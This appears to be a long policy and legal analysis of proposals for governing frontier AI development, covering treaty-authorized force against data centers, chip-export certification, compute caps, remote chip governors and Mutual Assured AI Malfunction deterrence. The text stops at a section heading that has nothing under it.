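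The legal defense of necessity fits uncontrolled AI better because it doesn't require an attack. A state may sometimes break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997 the ICJ said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but few experts would describe extinction from one training run that way. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression. At most, it might help B if B had seized A's chips as they passed through one of B's ports.

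### Private labs and unwilling hosts

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine looks relevant when a government refuses to stop a private lab. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Some American allies accept the doctrine, but other states reject it because the UN Charter contains no such exception.

The doctrine would not solve B's main problem, the lack of an armed attack. In 2014 the Islamic State group was already attacking Iraq, which had asked for American help, whereas the company in A has attacked nobody.

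Besides stricter regulation of AI and more investment in defenses against it, Terranova suggests dropping "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. That change would make a weak government safer from attack if it was trying to supervise a foreign lab but lacked the engineers to do it. Article XII contains no such protection and applies whether the host state ordered the run, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. A host that offered to shut the run down could argue that force was unnecessary, but it would have that chance only if the attacker had warned it first.

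### What a treaty can authorize

MIRI writes in its summary that the agreement "acknowledges the right" of states to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Article XII goes further and "authorizes" such operations. If states already have this right under the UN Charter, the article only adds a procedure. Otherwise, it would have to create the right, which it could do at most between the parties to the agreement.

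There is some precedent for such a clause. The founding treaty of the African Union, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Some lawyers think the members' advance consent makes such intervention lawful. Others reply that the UN Charter requires regional bodies to get the Security Council's authorization before they use force, and overrides conflicting treaties. The African Union's assembly must decide to intervene, whereas any single party could act under Article XII, so A would have consented to far more.

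A might also try to revoke its consent while the missiles were being prepared. In 2005 the ICJ held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory without any formality. Article XV of the MIRI drafts requires 12 months' notice before a party leaves. B would argue that A had accepted that delay, and A would argue that no state can sign away the right to refuse an attack.

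The law is clearer for a state that has not joined a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for such a state unless the state expressly accepts them in writing. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A ban on frontier training could become customary law if enough states followed it as a legal duty, but even then a breach would not by itself permit force.

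Under both drafts, a state that has withdrawn remains subject to protective actions. The drafters cite as precedent the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had withdrawn from the NPT. But the Council's decisions bind all UN members, so the sanctions do not show that North Korea's former treaty partners could have attacked it on their own authority.

The clause on force could make the whole treaty void. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside by agreement, and the parties cannot save it by removing the offending article. The ban on aggression is a standard example of such a norm. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as covering only lawful self-defense. The article would then authorize no force against non-parties that isn't already lawful.

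### The Security Council and its permanent members

The Security Council could provide the authority that the treaty lacks. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on the use of force online, notes that the Council can authorize force at a lower threshold than self-defense requires. Its example is a blockade, which would be unlawful if one state imposed it alone. The Council could declare unauthorized frontier training a threat to peace without finding that an attack had occurred, and its binding decisions would apply to A whether or not A had joined the treaty. In 2004 the Council required all states to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. A similar resolution could give every host state a duty to control AI training.

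A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. None of these countries would allow an attack on itself, and each could also veto an attack on an ally. The book's treaty gives them no veto on its own council, which could recommend protective action against the United States by majority vote, but that recommendation could not replace the Security Council's authorization. In the November draft, Russia, Britain and France lose their guaranteed seats on the treaty's council but keep their vetoes at the UN.

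Military power protects the leading host states at least as well as the law does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity", and leaves open whether cyberattacks would be enough. Article XII would therefore mainly threaten states without vetoes or nuclear weapons, although most frontier training takes place in the United States and China, which have both.

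### Pretext and open threats

A state could also misuse Article XII to protect its own lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. Such a state could call its attack a protective action, cite secret intelligence as evidence and delay its public statement for security reasons.

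The ban on ulterior aims might not stop a state from pursuing them. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action in Cyprus, but only to restore the constitutional order that the treaty guaranteed. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The MIRI drafts improve on that treaty by requiring a review by the council and a statement of when the action will end, but the November draft gives the United States and China a veto over the review.

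Agreements of this kind often leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when incentives are clear. Stating the threat also let them limit when and how parties may use force. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force in any case. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also says openly that signatories may need military force against a state determined to go ahead despite a ban.

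If leaders would use force anyway, written limits are better than none, and a host state can learn from them how to avoid an attack. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats as well as force, and the ICJ said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. An open threat against non-parties could therefore violate the Charter even if no one used force.

The threat could also undermine the consent of states that gave in to it. The drafters expect reluctant states to join partly because outsiders would lose access to AI chips or risk having their AI projects disrupted. Under the Vienna Convention, however, a treaty is void if it was brought about by an unlawful threat of force, so a state that joined to avoid airstrikes could later claim it was never bound. A state that joined only because others refused to sell it chips could not make that claim, since most lawyers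 read the rule as not covering economic pressure.

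## Cutting off chips and trade to states that do not regulate

Refusing to trade with a state raises far fewer legal obstacles than attacking its data center, so several proposals rely mainly on cutting off access to chips and trade. The most detailed, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes that an international body certify states and that its members restrict trade with states that fail certification.

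### Certifying states instead of firms

The body, an International AI Organization (IAIO), would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. It would then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Each state's own regulator, not the IAIO, would license companies.

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of license that a state might have to require. Developers would need one for any frontier model above, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. AI firms would need one to train with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need one, and their operators could not serve unlicensed firms. Operators would have to account for their chips and report customers who were training frontier models. The MIRI drafts prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but this scheme would allow it with a license.

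Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also ban exports of AI chips and other inputs to those states. In the stronger version, a state must adopt both bans to get its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own access to members' markets and AI chips.

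This approach is modeled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US regulator, for instance, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, similarly lists states with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that states will change their laws to keep their access to markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to measure whether money laundering fell.

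### A state with a data center and no AI law

Suppose state A has cheap gas and no AI law. A foreign company has built a data center there with 50,000 H100s and sells AI services abroad. Nobody claims the company has trained anything dangerous.

The IAIO would refuse to certify state A because A has no licensing law. That absence is itself the breach, so the IAIO would not need to find out what the chips were computing, which is the hardest part of detecting a secret training run.

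Members would then stop buying the data center's services. Its operator could not buy more chips from members or replace broken ones, so it would probably press State A's government to pass a law, or move elsewhere. The import ban could also reach a furniture maker in State A that used a local model to design its chairs.

The bans would cost A money and limit its growth, but they would not stop a determined government from using the chips it had. At full speed, the data center's 50,000 H100s would need 117 days to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and A could replace none, about 29,500 would still work after five years, and the same run would take 198 days.

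To get certified, A would have to pass a licensing law, adopt the trade bans if the stronger version applied, and show that its regulator worked. The IAIO would look at results as well as legal texts, so an unenforced law would not be enough. If A had too few engineers to inspect the data center, it could ask the IAIO to monitor the company, but A would still impose any penalties. ICAO gives comparable help. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

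State A could also move the project into its defense ministry. The scheme covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national AI laws often contain similar exemptions. Governments frequently leave their rules on military AI unpublished, so an outsider, such as a certifier, cannot tell whether a government has secret rules or none. Trager and colleagues accept the exemption because private firms do most frontier work and military agreements take longer to negotiate, but it gives governments an obvious way to avoid the scheme.

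### A compute cap with no trade penalty

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty for a global compute cap has no military exemption. Its parties would ban anyone from developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. The ban on possession goes further than the MIRI drafts, which leave existing models in use. Each party would also report the location of its large stocks of advanced chips and regularly test its plans for halting a dangerous training run.

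The draft is much weaker on enforcement. Parties would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council and negotiate to create an agency to verify compliance. Until that agency existed, they would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The draft does not ban selling chips or buying AI products. State A would lose nothing specific by staying out, and a party that broke the rules would face no automatic penalty. The Security Council could impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoed them. A party could also leave with six months' notice.

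### Chips that need permission to run

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines a compute cap with control over the chips. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Under his proposal, the United States would act first by asking companies not to start training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. It would encourage other host states to do the same and warn them that it might otherwise lift the pause.

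The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modeled on the IAEA. A state that signed the agreement would have to make its chip manufacturers build in the required controls and make owners report how much computation their chips performed. The agency would set the limits in discussion with the signatories. States that had not signed would lose access to high-end chips until they signed.

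The controls could also affect chips that a state already had. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster faster than 10¹⁸ operations per second, about the speed of 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Without it, the chips would stop. A chip's reply to a coded message could also show roughly where the chip was. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometers from the sender.

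With such chips, state A's data center might become useless soon after a dispute began. State A would also have to trust a foreign company, and the government with power over it, not to switch the data center off for some other reason. Aguirre suggests several governors could share control, so that chips would run only if enough of them agreed.

### Chips only for parties

Under the MIRI drafts, parties to the treaty would deny non-parties both chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-China coalition could attract nearly every other state by offering security and supervised access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions for those that still refused. They estimate that a halt binding only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

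State A would get its access by joining the treaty, declaring its data center and admitting inspectors. The American and Chinese governments would oversee the body that judged its compliance. If A stayed out, it would hold 50,000 chips that the treaty allows only parties to own. But A would not have agreed to that rule, and an export ban cannot take away chips it already has. The parties would have to persuade A to give them up, or resort to the sabotage and military force that Article XII allows.

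### How well chip denial works

All the plans that restrict chips depend on the supply chain having only a few companies. Besides TSMC, Aguirre points to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and to the few companies that design the chips. A state that lost access could not build a replacement industry within a few years. For a country like A, this is the strongest part of the plans.

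The United States already restricts chip exports. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022, and later extended restrictions to other places from which buyers might divert them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let eighteen close allies buy AI chips fairly freely and capped sales to most other countries. A certification scheme could use similar controls, but this rule classified countries mostly by their relations with Washington, not by whether they had an AI law.

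The rule also shows how quickly such policies can change. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A state that lost access to chips because it had no AI law might reasonably hope to regain it by paying instead of passing one.

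The suspected smuggling through Malaysia was worth more than $3 billion, enough to buy about 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices, nearly as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

Leaks on this scale are a serious problem for a treaty that has to prevent every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They matter much less for certification, because a company in A that bought smuggled chips still could not sell its services openly in member countries. Most governments host data centers for jobs and revenue, which a smuggler cannot provide.

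Aguirre thinks updates to software and firmware (the basic code built into a device) could add many of the controls to existing chips. Scher and colleagues reply that owners could decline the update. A government that has decided to defy the rules probably would, but a commercial operator that wants the manufacturer's support might accept it.

Under certification, the chips A already has become less of a problem over time if members keep building larger models under license, because A's old chips will fall further behind. Under a ban, they become more of a problem, because members stop building larger models while better training methods let A do more with the same chips every year.

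**China's own production.** In June 2025, a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip was then roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. That total was far below Nvidia's output but more than xAI used for Grok 4.

If China stayed outside the scheme, it could supply chips to a state that members had cut off. Existing export control groups try to prevent this by agreeing that no member will sell what another has refused to sell, but the agreement binds only members. Chinese production is therefore a serious weakness in a scheme run by the United States and its allies. It would do little harm if China joined, because the countries with the main chip industries would then be refusing the same buyers.

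### States too important to exclude

If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity, members would have to stop importing products made with American AI, including many that their own companies depend on. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally.

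Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of a few key markets could undo the stronger version of their scheme. If the United States left, each remaining member would have to stop buying American AI or lose its own certificate. Members would probably drop the requirement rather than do either. The FATF's treatment of the United States offers little reassurance. Its 2016 evaluation found that the United States did not comply with the standard on revealing who owns companies, yet the FATF has never put the country on either of its lists of problem countries.

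This is the most damaging objection, because it concerns the state that hosts most frontier training. The scheme could still work against A. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start it. If the United States and China were among them, nobody would need to force them to join. But they would be regulating themselves under standards they had helped to write, and either could leave if the standards became inconvenient.

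### Whether trade law allows the bans

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally ban trade or discriminate between one another. Trager and colleagues argue that their scheme would qualify for the WTO exceptions for national security and for protecting life and health.

The security exception lets a government do what "it considers necessary", but for trade in goods it applies only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel decided it could review whether such an emergency existed. A's failure to pass an AI law would be hard to describe as one.

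The health exception is more promising. A panel would weigh how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much the ban restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. In a close precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it expected other countries to copy the US program. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a revised ban that exempted countries whose programs were comparably effective.

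The IAIO could meet that standard if it let states write different laws to achieve the same result and treated all states alike. A ban on A's chips or AI services would be fairly easy to defend, but a ban on its furniture would be harder because refusing furniture would do little to make AI safer. Even if A won its case, the losing member could block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. Trade law would probably affect how the bans are designed more than it would prevent them.

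### States with no say in the rules

Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on the IAIO's board. They also suggest giving more say to the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does by reserving board seats for those most advanced in nuclear technology. A state like A would have limited influence and might not learn the reasons for a rule, because frontier states could recommend a standard without giving the technical explanation, to protect their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues admit that such a recommendation may persuade others less.

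They also consider starting with a club of aligned countries. A club could agree faster and share sensitive information more easily, but states outside it would see its standards as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them. This problem is worse in the November MIRI draft, because its council has only two members.

One resentful small state could do little about this, but many could create a market for a supplier that attached no conditions. Events in mid-2026 gave them a reason to want one, when US licensing requirements applied to AI models as well as chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the company concerned could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on July 1. A government that had relied on that model would have good reason to ask, before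 joining any scheme, whether passing the required laws would guarantee its access.

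## How deterrence by mutual sabotage would work

Certification and treaties work only if states agree on common rules. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, sets out a form of deterrence that needs no such agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's project that comes close to superintelligence, and governments hold their own projects back because they expect this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data supplier Scale AI.

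### Why not a voluntary halt

Hendrycks and colleagues turned to deterrence partly because they expect voluntary moratoria to fail. Under a typical proposal, developers would stop once tests showed that a model had a hazardous ability, such as hacking. The three object that armed forces want exactly those abilities. They also call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so would continue too.

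Hendrycks also does not expect companies to stop on their own. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, he says competition largely determines what they do, so people who want change should press their governments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Hendrycks' doubt applies to any such promise that outsiders cannot check.

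The objection is strong against the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested, but much weaker against the MIRI drafts, which back their limits with inspections and the threat of force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also challenges the assumption that governments will want to continue, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the opposite plan, in which the United States would build superintelligence first through a new Manhattan Project and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks says satellites would reveal the data center and foreign governments would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared, which would give those governments time to interfere.

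### The argument for sabotage

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the case for MAIM begins with the claim that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could use the system against its rivals. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI that finds nuclear submarines or designs an effective missile defense, which could leave a rival unable to answer a nuclear attack.

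Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expect. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. Better safety research would not reassure other states much either, because it makes loss of control less likely but leaves the builder with more usable power.

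Rivals also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are large and give off so much heat, that most labs have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Trying to fix these weaknesses would slow down a builder's AI work.

A government that understands all this should expect to lose the project and decide not to attempt it. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the argument to the United States and China. In this account, China expects superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, so it threatens or carries out sabotage, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Each step depends on the one before, so if each of the three had an 80% chance, the whole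 sequence would have about a 51% chance.

The main red line, the act that would trigger sabotage, is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues define this as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors rather than only assist people. Hendrycks imagines a lab replacing about 200 researchers with 100,000 AI copies that each work 100 times as fast as a human. The copies would do the work of 10 million people, or 50,000 times that of the original staff. Progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments still take time and chips, but the lab might quickly pull far ahead of its rivals.

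According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the plan assumes that rivals can detect some level of progress and intervene early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Critics doubt that rivals can do this, or that the threat would stop a determined government.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts while its rival's project is unfinished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that saboteurs might stay anonymous. Nuclear retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

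The language was less consistent at first. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 TIME article by two of the strategy's authors, argued that the United States should make clear that destabilizing projects would "provoke retaliation". The retaliation would be cyberattacks on the projects themselves, so the action is the same, but "retaliation" suggests a penalty for something already done.

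*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that helps explain why fear of disaster restrains nuclear powers more than AI developers. A state considering a nuclear first strike is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the value of winning equals

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. If we ignore I, an attack with a π of 50% is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than D. If π is 10%, winning must be worth more than nine times D. When retaliation is nearly certain, no realistic gain from winning would justify an attack.

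In the paper's model of a race to AGI, even a terrible expected disaster gives neither state a reason to hold back, because a state that waits does not make a global catastrophe less likely. Its rival may cause one anyway. MAIM would change this by letting the state that waits stop its rival.

Strategists call the threat of sabotage deterrence by denial, because it discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens a penalty that outweighs the gain. Suppose a government values superintelligence at $2 trillion and a project costs $200 billion. With a 50% chance of success, the project is worth $800 billion on average after costs. If the threat of sabotage cuts that chance to 5%, the project loses $100 billion on average, even if nobody punishes the government for trying.

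### Description and advice

Delaney distinguishes two conclusions that readers have confused. One is a prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that the United States and China increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under the continuing threat of sabotage. He says the original strategy defended both. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the resulting standoff is too dangerous to encourage.

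Hendrycks and colleagues are also inconsistent about when the standoff begins. They write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but that such a standoff "may soon exist". The TIME article says MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea had China's attention yet.

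The present-tense claim is fair if it means only that rivals could disable a data center. Deterrence also requires a rival willing to do it and a host government that changes its plans because it expects sabotage. According to Hendrycks, those conditions did not yet hold in March 2025. Stokes' call in 2026 for a government exercise on intervention suggests that Washington still had no settled policy.

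The advice can be useful even if the description is premature, because states that expect to fear each other's AI projects have a reason to agree on warnings and inspections beforehand.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks the actions a state might take, from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five rungs:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centers
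5. wider hostilities

A government needs espionage to judge whether a project is dangerous, though espionage alone doesn't stop the project. At the last stage of escalation, the conflict extends beyond AI, and a host state that thought it was risking one data center could end up in a general war.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives and "not advocating" attacks. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" because states could disable projects by less hostile means. According to Wilkins, Stokes thinks cyberattacks on AGI systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation. These are judgments about how a frightened government would react, and there is no precedent for sabotaging a superpower's most important AI project.

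Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss the ladder in advance so that a host doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They add that if talks fail, the host can learn from an early act of sabotage that it has crossed a line. This works only if the host recognizes the sabotage. Covert sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical failure may delay a project without warning the host.

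### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. Several of the proposed measures depend on the host state.

Hendrycks wants AI data centers built at remote sites with their own power supplies. An attack on one would then be less likely to kill bystanders or cut off electricity to a city, so the host would have less reason to escalate. The principle is similar to one from the Cold War, when planners came to prefer aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities.

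Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments against burying their data centers or otherwise making them much harder to sabotage. An underground site would take years longer to build and cost far more, insiders could still damage the project, and rivals could attack before it was finished. They compare a promise not to harden data centers to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

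*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a further reason for this advice. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable". Rivals would then have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war. The advice is still hard for a host government to follow, because it means leaving one of the country's most valuable industries open to attack by its main rival.

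**Inspections.** Rivals that can see what a data center is doing are less likely to attack one that only serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a data center's code on-site and report only whether the project complied with agreed limits. The host could then reassure its rivals without revealing a company's trade secrets. Both sides would first have to trust the inspecting system, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the idea as speculative.

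States could go further and agree to give one another off-switches for dangerous projects. This resembles Aguirre's suggestion that several parties share control over whether chips run. Unlike sabotage, a switch would have the host's consent, which removes most of the legal difficulty, and a mistaken shutdown could be reversed. But the host would have to let a rival interrupt private companies' work, perhaps including services that hospitals or banks rely on.

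### Keeping chips from rogue actors

Deterrence assumes that the people running a project want to survive and have something to lose. Terrorists and others whom Hendrycks calls "rogue actors" may not fit that assumption, and they may have no known location to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair MAIM with nonproliferation.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. The TIME article proposes treating chips more like uranium, with tight records of their movements, built-in limits on what they can do, and federal powers to shut down illegal distribution. Information security means protecting a model's parameters so nobody can steal and run a copy. AI security means building safeguards into the model and its services. The Center for AI Safety compares these to the checks DNA synthesis companies use to avoid supplying anyone making a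 biological weapon. Hendrycks estimated in 2025 that testing a model for malicious uses before release would take about a week.

He thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this even while they compete over AI. Neither country benefits if a terrorist group can make a biological weapon or attack power grids. But US export controls treat China as one of the main buyers to exclude, so a state that houses chips could face demands to keep them from terrorists under one policy and from China under another.

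The advice on information security is awkward to combine with the advice against hardening. Hendrycks wants labs to be secure enough to stop criminals, but does not want them to try to keep out a superpower. He thinks that level of security would take many years to reach, make it harder to employ foreign researchers, and make the standoff less stable. A host government would have to explain to its public why it was leaving labs vulnerable to Chinese or American spies.

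### What a host state could lose

Suppose a private company in state A hands all its research over to AI systems in a new data center. State A's government did not order this. It has a licensing law, and its inspectors have found no violation. Intelligence analysts in state B conclude that the company could have superintelligence within a year.

Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, A would owe B nothing if its law and inspectors satisfied the duty of due diligence.

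Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable a project if any of them believes that it poses an unacceptable risk. B could act without a treaty with A, a ruling or proof of negligence. A could supervise its companies well and still lose the data center, while a careless government whose companies were far behind the frontier would lose nothing. MAIM therefore makes a host answerable only in the sense that it may suffer the consequences, which depend on what the project could do and what rivals fear, not on whether the government is at fault.

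A state that takes countermeasures by mistake has to answer for them. But if B covertly sabotages a harmless project, A may never learn who did it, and the company may think its own engineers made an error.

Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute that A had done nothing to provoke B. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defense. They admit that most governments do not yet see it this way, but they expect norms to change. Present law does not support their argument. It also fits a government-led bid for dominance better than this case, where A's government had no such plan.

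A should learn what its companies are doing before B does. Hendrycks imagines officials in the White House Situation Room hearing of a large new Chinese project without knowing how far American companies have got, because the government has stopped requiring reports. He suggests that companies tell the US government at least what they tell foreign regulators. A could use such reports to stop a recursion itself or to show B that none was under way.

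A could also try to make B less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to trample them. It suggests that making them more confident of this, even if not certain, might keep them from starting a preventive war. But A's promises about how it would use the system would address only half of the dilemma, because B would still worry that the company might lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that risk would gravely concern even A's allies.

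A small state that rents land and power to an American company would be in a weaker position. It could suffer an attack meant to stop the United States, and it would lack the cyber forces to deter one by threatening another state's project. Its best protection would be a contract that let it inspect the site and stop the work, though it could lose Washington's support if it used that power against an American company.

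Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. *Against racing to AGI* calls it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently, though it might slow it. Hendrycks would eventually allow an intelligence recursion under multilateral control, with clear arrangements for sharing the benefits. Until rivals agree on those arrangements, A's government cannot tell the company when it may resume its research without risking sabotage.

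## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a host state

David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, doubts that MAIM would persuade host governments to hold their AI projects back. His essay *Refining MAIM*, for MIRI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
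3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the possible net gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar critique in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They name seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as an unmistakable attack and near-certain retaliation, and find no clear equivalent for any of them in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence itself has lasted even though its assumptions have come under strain. Their reply is fair, because a weakness on one condition makes deterrence less reliable without ruling it out. The importance of each weakness therefore has to be judged separately.

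### Approaching the red line in small steps

The main red line in MAIM is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis objects that AI speeds up researchers' work without a sudden jump. A lab could therefore approach a recursion in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building AI.

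A lab might also get most of the benefit of a recursion without technically starting one. If people still did 5% of the research at their old speed and AI did the other 95% almost instantly, research would go about 20 times as fast. Because it would not be fully autonomous, the host government could truthfully say that its lab had never started a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". In their plan, talks and early acts of sabotage would make the line clearer over time. Delaney's longer study for the Institute for AI Policy and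 Strategy (IAPS) gives another example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

These examples show that vague threats can deter. Such threats are less useful against salami slicing, because a state that blacks out another country's power grid knows it has done something extraordinary, while a lab that automates a little more of its research each month takes no step that differs much from the last. A rival could close the loophole by tying its threat to the speed of research instead of the absence of people, but it would then have to measure that speed from outside the lab.

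### Whether a recursion takes days or months

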